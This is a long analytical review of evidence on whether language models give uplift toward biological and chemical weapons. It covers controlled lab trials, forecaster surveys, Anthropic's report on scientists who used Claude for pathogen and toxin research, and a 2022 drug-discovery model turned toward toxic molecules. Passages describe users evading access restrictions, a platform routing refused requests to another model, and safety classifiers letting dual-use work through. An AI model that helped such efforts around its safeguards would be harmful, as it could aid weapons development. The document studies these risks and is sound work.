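Automated tests add little evidence of how much models help. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models 408 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, and guessing would score 25%. The test has no score for people with internet access, so it can't show uplift, and it leaves out anything too sensitive to publish. No chemistry study yet matches the trial by Zhang and colleagues, which was itself small.

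### The sceptics' case

The best-known sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), came out before most of these trials. It examined the early studies and concluded that language models posed no immediate biological risk.

One objection was that the studies were poor. In the first studies, groups of students used models to plan an attack, with alarming results, but no comparison group did the same task with only the internet. Once researchers added that comparison, the effect seemed to disappear. Trials by the RAND Corporation with 45 people and by OpenAI with 100 people found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving enough detail to judge it. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in most of these studies.

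Later work has answered part of this objection. Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic both included internet-only groups and found significant uplift on desk tasks. They also tested much better models than GPT-4, which the OpenAI trial used. Even at the time, a non-significant result from a small trial was weak evidence that models gave no help, because such a trial could easily miss a moderate effect. Some of the criticism still applies, though, because the groups remain small, AI companies still run many of the trials, and Deloitte, which bought Gryphon in 2024, designed Anthropic's protocol trial.

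Peppin and colleagues raise the other objection, which is harder to answer. They argue that information is only one requirement for an attack, which also takes materials, equipment, laboratory skill and a way to release the result. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. If the other requirements remain out of reach, better plans may change very little. They want researchers to study all of these requirements instead of testing what models know.

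Desk studies cannot show how much models help with laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues call that an open question, and an eight-week laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found much weaker effects than their study did. Anthropic is unsure how uplift in its trials translates to the real world, and adds that some experts think the importance of tacit knowledge may be overstated.

Even researchers who want firm limits on dangerous models have run into this problem. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive limits that all AI companies could share. For each kind of attack, they estimate the yearly harm as

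number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success,

and subtract what the harm would be without AI. For software attacks they found enough data to make a rough estimate. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. Desk trials bear on only part of the middle term, the chance of success, and that chance also depends on every later step in the laboratory.

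## The eight-week laboratory trial and its reanalysis

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, learning part of the work of making a virus. About half of them could use the best language models of the time, and the others had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people with models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks.

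The trial is a good test of the idea that people can supply whatever a model lacks. The models mostly answered questions, and each participant asked an average of 23 a day. The participants supplied the persistence, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. If expert knowledge and an ordinary person's persistence were enough, the group with models should have done much better.

### What the participants had to do

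Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology than most people. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

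The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The main result was the share of participants who completed the whole core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. The virus cannot reproduce by itself, which makes it safer to study, and it is generally easier to make than influenza.

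For each task the organisers stated a goal and gave no method. Participants had to find a procedure, work out which equipment they needed, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

People in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block answers about dangerous biology. The internet group could use search engines, watch YouTube and read forums, but the organisers blocked language models and the AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could post questions or message anyone for help.

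### How many people succeeded

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without them. The table combines the main figures from the paper with those in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
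| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large for the model group about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% threshold. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts.

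Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture did pass the significance threshold, with 79.7% succeeding with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). But this result deserves less weight, because leaving out people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable, and testing several tasks makes a low P value more likely to occur by chance.

Models seem to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the final step of cloning. The 21 steps are not independent evidence, since a group that gets more people started on a task will tend to stay ahead at the later steps. In a statistical analysis that treated each task as a sequence, the probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%,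 depending on the task.

Someone who has reached a late step by week eight might finish by week twelve, so partial progress could matter to a patient attacker. The trial ended too soon to show whether that progress would have led to more completions.

### Why nine completions can't show much

Only nine people finished in total. If two more people with models had finished, their group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's instead of lower.

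The organisers chose the trial's size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence, but far fewer did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant on the test the researchers used. That is 17% of the model group, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. If models had doubled people's chances, the model group would most likely have had about ten completions, and the researchers would have reported "no significant difference".

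Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. They decided to do this after seeing the results, so the analysis is more suggestive than conclusive. Each ratio below is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Estimate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, counted directly | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, from the pooled analysis | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
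| A typical task of this kind, from the pooled analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The best guess is therefore that models helped modestly. The pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability that they raise the chance of success at a typical task at all. (The upper limit of 2.62 appears twice by coincidence.)

The intervals make a fivefold increase very unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions. They are consistent with a doubling, no effect, or people performing somewhat worse with a model. They also apply only to the average novice, not the most capable ones.

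The conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But participants could work only during the sessions and had to stop after eight weeks. These differences affected both groups, so it is hard to say whether they would make the effect of models larger or smaller.

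### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

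The forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model. They predicted 27%, but a result of 4 in 77 makes a true success rate above about 13% unlikely, even with so few participants. However, the predicted rise from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside all three intervals in the table above, so the trial can't show that the forecasters were wrong about how much models multiply a novice's chances.

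After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. They apparently considered novices' laboratory skill only one part of the risk.

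### Where the models' advice went wrong

The participants' models included o3, which had outscored most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests overstate how much a model can help beginners, who may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Many participants also made limited use of the models. About 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of unhealthy cells or unfamiliar equipment might have helped. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

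In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation published a closer look at the records. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes how the team read participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks, focusing on the cloning task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. This planning can be done at a desk, and a model with the right information ought to be good at it.

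The original analysis recorded almost no failures at this stage. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, it counted 56 as requesting the right ones. Since only 12 people went on to complete the task, practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including some they did not need, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt.

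| Stage of the cloning task | People | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The overall success rate of 20% (12 of 60) understates how well the novices did at the practical work, because 31 of them had already made a wrong choice at the desk and could not have succeeded however skilful they were. Of the other 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%. Wrong choices account for 31 of the 48 failures, and the practical stage for at most 17.

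The true success rate for the practical work is probably below 41%. That figure covers only the 29 people who chose the right pieces and method, and they were probably better prepared or more careful than average, which would have helped them in the laboratory too. Nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with the right pieces and method. The rate for all 60 would be 20% if none of the 31 would have succeeded, and 41% if they would have done as well as the 29. It could be higher only if the people who chose wrongly were better at the practical work, which seems unlikely.

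The same figures give a rough limit on what better advice could have achieved. If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That is 32% of the whole model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Correct advice might therefore have produced a substantial uplift on this task, though most people would still have failed.

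Participants also consulted models during the practical work, so some of the 17 later failures may have been due to bad advice rather than poor technique. The reanalysis weakens the case that lack of practical skill was the main obstacle in cloning. It provides less evidence about virus production, which had similarly low success rates.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants. In the example they highlight, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. The newer models also handle poorly written questions much better, which could be particularly useful to novices, who often don't know which details a model needs.

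Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a future trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but a correct recommendation helps only if the person follows it and can carry out the next steps. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change in a 2026 repeat. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence.

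### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

An earlier trial's results were more favorable to models, but it had far too few participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Over about three days, they had to get harmless bacteria to take up a supplied gene and produce a protein from it. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet.

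On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who did not have it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would give its users a lead at least this large about 26% of the time. The paper's figures for second attempts are inconsistent. It describes one more success in each group, which would bring the totals to four with o1 and two in the internet group, but then gives the internet group's total as three.

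The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to write another question to the model. This was reasonable in a pilot study meant to find out how to run such trials, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret, because some participants who succeeded might have failed without an expert's help.

The most useful findings concern how people used the models. In early tests, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of uplift should concentrate on details like these instead of statistical significance. Developers can use such details to decide what to fix or restrict, though they don't give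 policymakers a measure of how large the uplift is.

Los Alamos National Laboratory says the findings show ways that AI can uplift novices, for both beneficial and potentially malicious purposes. The paper makes a weaker claim, that its results are "consistent with" uplift.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about these trials is over how much tacit knowledge matters. If the hardest part of making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge, a model's expertise in desk tasks may add little. But if novices can pick up the necessary skills in a few weeks, desk work, where models are strongest, makes up a larger share of the difficulty.

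Romero-Severson and colleagues take the first view, writing that a lack of skill often hinders an untrained person more than a lack of knowledge. The larger trial gives this view some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues think that demonstrations may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than text. Participants who used the models also became less confident in them, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

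The SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue the opposite in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, objecting that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months by their estimate, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

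Jia and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that basic skills are within reach: the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the thousands of students who engineer living things for an annual competition. These figures show that many people have laboratory skills, but they are weaker evidence about someone working alone, because most students learn from teachers in laboratories that other people have set up.

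The Active Site trial is better evidence on this point because nobody taught the participants. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. Five people in that group completed the entire core sequence without any AI. But the great majority of both groups failed to complete the sequence, even with the laboratory and materials provided. The low success rate in virus production is hard to interpret because people could attempt it only after succeeding at cell culture, and some had little time left by then.

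The trial counts against treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier that keeps novices out, because some of it can evidently be learned from videos and practice. Whether that is enough for a dangerous project depends on whether the simplest routes to harm require expert judgement. Jia and colleagues believe they don't. Public evidence can't settle this, and people who know the details have good reasons not to publish them.

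Current models may not be able to supply expert judgement where it is necessary. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, most of them about what to do after seeing earlier results. (The test is separate from the older LAB-Bench.) Each model received the evidence the scientists had at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks.

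The models generally interpreted the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge needed to choose better. Reilly and colleagues therefore seem to have found a weakness in how the models apply their knowledge. An expert might be able to supply such a hint, but a novice would not know that one was needed.

### The missing trials with experts

People with some training may gain more from models in the laboratory than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and catch wrong answers. Such people are also a realistic source of danger. Members with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

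Yet by mid-2026 nobody had published a trial comparing how experts perform in a wet lab with and without a language model, and none appears to have been published since. In the desk trials described earlier, biologists wrote plans but didn't carry them out. The Active Site trial can't show how much models help experts in the lab, because its participants lacked the knowledge that might have made the models useful.

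The closest published work is an experiment by OpenAI in which a model proposed changes to a cloning procedure, human scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to suggest further changes. Its best combination of changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient. This is good evidence that a model can improve laboratory work when competent people do the practical part. But OpenAI notes that the gains are specific to its set-up. The experiment also had no comparison group of scientists trying to improve the procedure without the model, so we can't tell how much the model added to what scientists could have done themselves.

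Novices still matter, partly because they far outnumber experts. If the wish to cause mass harm is equally rare in both groups, most people who have it are novices, and a small increase in each novice's chance of success could add as much danger overall as a large increase in each expert's. But experts start much closer to success, so a model could become dangerous in their hands well before a trial with novices shows any effect.

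In reflections on the trial published by METR (2026), co-author Luca Righetti explains why experts are harder to study. They are difficult to recruit, especially in teams. Success is harder to define when they are trying to do something new, and research that could be misused needs closer supervision. Money is less of an obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than Righetti's estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, though the trial took four people more than a year.

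The trial also lagged behind AI development, since companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check whether faster written tests still predict what people can do. Righetti also warns that a trial may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because many participants may be slow to learn how to use it well and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Active Site wants to repeat its study as models improve and thinks it could extend the method to PhD students.

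## Scientists who used Claude for work on pathogens and toxins

Nobody has published a laboratory trial of how much language models help trained biologists, but there is some evidence of what these biologists use them for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. These scientists already had training, institutions and, in some cases, laboratories that work with dangerous viruses, so they could supply much of what a model lacks.

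Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. It says they evaded its restrictions on where Claude is available, and it banned their accounts. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not the stronger Fable or Mythos models.

### What Claude did

| Research | What Claude did | Model | Whether safeguards stopped it |
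|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Later edited research documents | Not named | Blocked the grant application, but not the later editing |
| Avian influenza | Helped plan studies, analysed data, edited text | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Not on these weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses | Drafted a whole grant application | Opus 5 | No |
| Venoms | Helped build an atlas of toxins and software to design new ones | Not named | Mostly not |
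| Redesigned toxins | Helped with computer design and progress reports | Not named | Mostly not |

Anthropic estimates how much Claude helped in only one case, the avian influenza work. It says that Claude's help across all the dual-use research it has found ranged from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration".

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on the virus's ability to spread and to escape the immune system. Such work can help with vaccine design, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was also concerned because the scientists planned to do the work at a military research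 institute.

The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, so Claude gave no help with it. The scientists may have found help elsewhere, because the developer of their platform, which served dozens of life scientists, arranged for another company's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic does not name the other model or say whether it answered. If it answered as well as Claude could have, Claude's refusal prevented very little.

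Claude later edited documents from the same research, and Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a proposal. The editing probably added little to the science, because the researchers already had something to write up. But they were still able to use Claude for the project after the safeguards stopped one request.

### Weeks of clerical help and an hour of drafting

The avian influenza researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals and why it can cause severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. The viruses studied have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Knowing what might allow them to do so could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The experiments themselves could also lead to an accident.

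Over several weeks the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The model drew on the scientific literature, helped plan studies and interpret data, and suggested which experiments to prioritize. The plan was at a very early stage, but Anthropic thinks the research group probably had samples of the virus. The researcher kept the project going and decided what to ask, so the weeks of work do not show that the model has long-horizon autonomy.

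Anthropic judges that Claude gave "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design", and that a more capable model would have helped much more. "Clerical" is an odd word for designing a study or deciding which experiment matters most. But Anthropic's low estimate of Claude's help is plausible, because Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 are weak at expert biology. Even the best models of late 2026 often chose badly when Reilly and colleagues asked them to pick a laboratory's next experiment. However, Anthropic based its estimate on reading the exchanges, and nobody knows how the researcher would have done without Claude.

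Anthropic says researchers did this work on weaker models because its classifiers block such research on stronger ones. That may be right, but the records would look much the same if the researchers had chosen weaker models because they were cheaper.

The orthopoxvirus case involved a much stronger model. Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. A user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the doses, the statistical plans and what to do if something went wrong. The application described access to high-containment facilities and planned work with live viruses.

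The classifier did not block this because the stated aim was to understand how the viruses disable the immune system and to confirm that removing a gene weakens them. Anthropic adds that the knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the viruses' ability to disable the immune system. Contrary to Anthropic's report, Gounder describes the aim as making the viruses better at escaping immune defences.

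Opus 5 therefore did more of the scientific work in an hour than the weaker models seem to have done in weeks. The comparison is imperfect because drafting an application and supporting a research project are different tasks. Anthropic also does not say whether the application was good or won funding. The draft may have been complete but flawed, since biologists' plans in Anthropic's own trials contained critical errors even when the biologists had help from a stronger model.

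How much the draft mattered also depends on what was holding the laboratory back. If, to use invented numbers, writing an application takes six weeks and the experiments take three years, cutting the writing to an hour shortens the project by less than 4%. Paperwork is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a laboratory that already has the viruses, facilities and staff. The hypothesis and the design could matter more. Opus 5 gave the scientists expertise if they could not have produced these as well themselves. Otherwise, it mainly saved them time. It isn't clear from Anthropic's account which happened.

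The safeguards worked roughly as intended in these two cases. The stronger model helped with a project whose stated aim was to weaken a virus, while the project Anthropic found more alarming got weaker help. But this protects people only if a project's stated aim is a good guide to how its results will be used.

### Why the toxin work went ahead

As part of a state-supported research programme, a researcher used Claude to develop an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and then software that proposes improved versions of them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Some of the toxins act on targets involved in pain and others on targets involved in paralysis, so the same software could propose either a medicine or a poison.

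The other researcher used Claude to redesign various toxins on a computer as part of a national programme, and again described the work mostly in medical terms. The researcher also wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. This could be a sign of harmful intent, but scientists also keep unpublished work confidential for ordinary reasons.

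Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through "by design". It is meant to stop novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. These users were trained scientists, the compounds were new, and toxins, unlike viruses, do not spread between people. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, it described them as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in weapons development.

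A wider filter would have stopped the toxin work, but it would also have blocked a lot of medical research. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines and muscle spasms. A chemist who asks how to change a toxin's effect on nerves might be developing a weapon or a drug, and the request may be worded the same way in either case. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably tell such users apart, and that the safe way to offer these abilities is through trusted access.

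Anthropic could not determine what the work was for, even though it had the requests and information about the accounts. This is better evidence that useful and dangerous skills overlap than a high score on a virology test, which can only show that a model has knowledge someone might misuse.

### The toxic-molecule experiment of 2022

Drug designers had already faced the same problem with an older kind of AI. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to speak about how people might misuse its methods. The company's scientists wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

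Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues used their company's software, which proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally rewarded a predicted useful effect and penalized predicted toxicity, but the scientists changed the penalty into a reward. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Ekins reproduces the opening page of the resulting 2022 paper in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. It says that the list included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent VX.

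The software produced only a list of molecules, and it was not a language model. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) notes that nobody made any of the molecules. The scientists also chose not to narrow the list by computer. As a result, nobody knows how many of the new molecules are as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could make them.

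That matters a lot, because a chemist would have to make each molecule before testing it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, made a broader version of this objection in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. She said past programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that producing so many candidates so easily could still speed up the process. Both may be right, but a faster start doesn't help much if someone is stuck at a later step. A lack of ideas for poisons was probably never the main obstacle, since the known nerve agents are already lethal in tiny amounts.

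The experiment is stronger evidence that the useful and harmful skills can be closely connected. A company that wants safe drugs has to predict which molecules are toxic, and anyone with such a predictor can look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Urbina told Scientific American that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had previously used the same software to look for molecules that act on the same target in the body as VX and might treat diseases such as Alzheimer's.

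Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that some experts want to make AI safer for science by favouring systems built for a specific research purpose, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, over agents that plan and act for themselves. The drug company's software was also built for a specific purpose and had no long-horizon autonomy, yet its designers turned it towards poisons in an evening by changing what it rewarded.

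Language models may make such specialised tools easier to build. In the venom case, Claude helped develop software that proposes new toxins, broadly similar to what the drug company had built itself. A model can now provide some of the programming and scientific knowledge needed to build such a tool, but the user still needs suitable data and enough expertise to judge the results.

Ekins and his co-authors were uneasy about publishing their 2022 paper. According to Ekins, they removed details before submitting it, and the editor and reviewers then removed more. The paper led to briefings at the White House and discussions with several other government bodies, but in a later talk Ekins still asked whether they should have published it at all.

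### The sweep of 30 days

Besides the five cases, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder notes that Anthropic does not say how many had this potential. If "most" means more than half, the number was at most about 17 and could have been far lower.

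Anthropic does not describe all 35 as efforts with "potentially concerning activity", although McPhillips does in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN story. The monthly count also cannot be multiplied by 12 to estimate a yearly total, because a research project usually lasts much longer than a month and the same projects would be counted repeatedly. The sweep covered only activity that Anthropic could link to these institutions, so it left out scientists elsewhere and people who use open-weight models.

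The sweep does suggest that the five cases were not flukes. Scientists at institutions that concern Anthropic regularly use Claude, mostly for the same things as other scientists.

### Whether any of this was weapons work

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it is impossible to tell from these cases whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. The pathogens currently threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement does not prove that a programme is offensive either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, the institutions' connections, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active programme.

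Koblentz accepts that the scientists' covert use of Claude could mean they wanted secrecy, which can be a sign of weapons work. But they may simply have wanted the best tools for their research and careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the scientists could be legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues get.

The second explanation is stronger than it may look. In a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, everyone who uses it has got round the rules, including a botanist who wants help with statistics. Breaking the rules is therefore almost no evidence that a researcher works on weapons. Suppose that 1 in 100 researchers who use Claude in such a country works for a weapons programme. Learning that one of them used it covertly leaves the chance at about 1 in 100. A sign three times as common among weapons scientists,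 as deliberate vagueness might be, would raise it only to about 3 in 100. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any sign that innocent people often show too.

Anthropic answers part of this by pointing to the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. Scientists can therefore be sincere about their aims and still contribute to a weapon, so an innocent explanation does not prove innocence. But treating such an explanation as evidence of guilt would cast suspicion on ordinary research, which looks just as innocent.

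Two former US officials who read Anthropic's account before publication were more alarmed. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz, quotes Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build harmful pathogens.

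Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Weber also argued that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons. If so, that is a reason to be careful about whom these models help, but it does not link any of the five projects to such a programme.

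Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence that significant dual-use research is associated with "state actors of concern" who routinely evade its controls. It does not consider them evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". That judgment is reassuring and seems right, since nobody has shown that any of the research harmed anyone or produced a weapon. The claim about state actors is harder for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic names none of them.

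The scientists' motives matter less for judging whether a model's research skills are dangerous than for judging who is breaking the weapons treaties, because a model that can draft a sound proposal for a vaccine laboratory could also draft one for a weapons laboratory. The more serious gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison group. The cases show that trained people use models for sensitive research and that safeguards let some of it through, but not how much further the scientists got than they would have with the internet and their colleagues.

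### Relying on Anthropic's account

Everything known about the five cases comes from Anthropic. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, mentions accusations that AI companies stir up panic to show how powerful their models are, and quotes a critic on X who complained of claims that "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair in that, without names or transcripts, outsiders can't check what the scientists asked, how well Claude answered or why Anthropic found an institution suspicious. Weber and Monarez read Anthropic's account early, but checking it would require examining the conversations behind it.

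Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since the account supports its argument for restricting the most capable models to approved users. But much of the account is unflattering to the company. Its filter let most of the toxin work through, one of its better models wrote an entire application on orthopoxviruses, and a platform operator it had banned was back within days. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these details out. This makes the description of what Claude did fairly credible, but the claims about the users' connections deserve more caution.

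Some news reports made the findings sound more definite than they are. Vicens and Baptista (2026) open their Reuters story, *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, by saying that Anthropic broke up attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic wrote only that the research could support such development. According to the subtitle of Gounder's article, Anthropic blocked five concerning chats, but in three of the cases the classifier did not block the work and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

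Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no other private company has published evidence of possible misuse of its own products for biological weapons. Such misuse may be rare elsewhere, but it is just as likely that other companies have not looked for it or have chosen not to publish what they found. No US law requires them to look or to publish. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases and noted that it did so voluntarily.

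## What long-horizon autonomy adds in attacks on networks

The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases ran their own projects and asked Claude for help. People who break into computer networks also have to keep a project going, often through dozens of steps they can't plan in advance. AI systems can now do much of this work for them. Attacks on networks are therefore the best evidence that some of the danger appears only when a model can carry out a whole operation.

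### The stages of an intrusion

A flaw in one program rarely gives attackers the data they want, because it is usually on another machine. Attackers first find out which systems an organisation runs and which they can reach from outside. Then they get into one machine, through a software flaw or a stolen password, and look for others connected to it. They collect more passwords and permissions until they can reach the data, which they copy, alter or destroy. They have to avoid attracting attention throughout.

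A biologist can write most of a laboratory protocol in advance, but an attacker can't do the same for a network they have never seen. Each step depends on what the last one turned up, so someone has to keep deciding what to do next. In the same way, a burglar in an office block might find a staff badge in the post room and discover that it opens the third floor, where someone has left the key to the safe. The burglar could not have planned this from the street.

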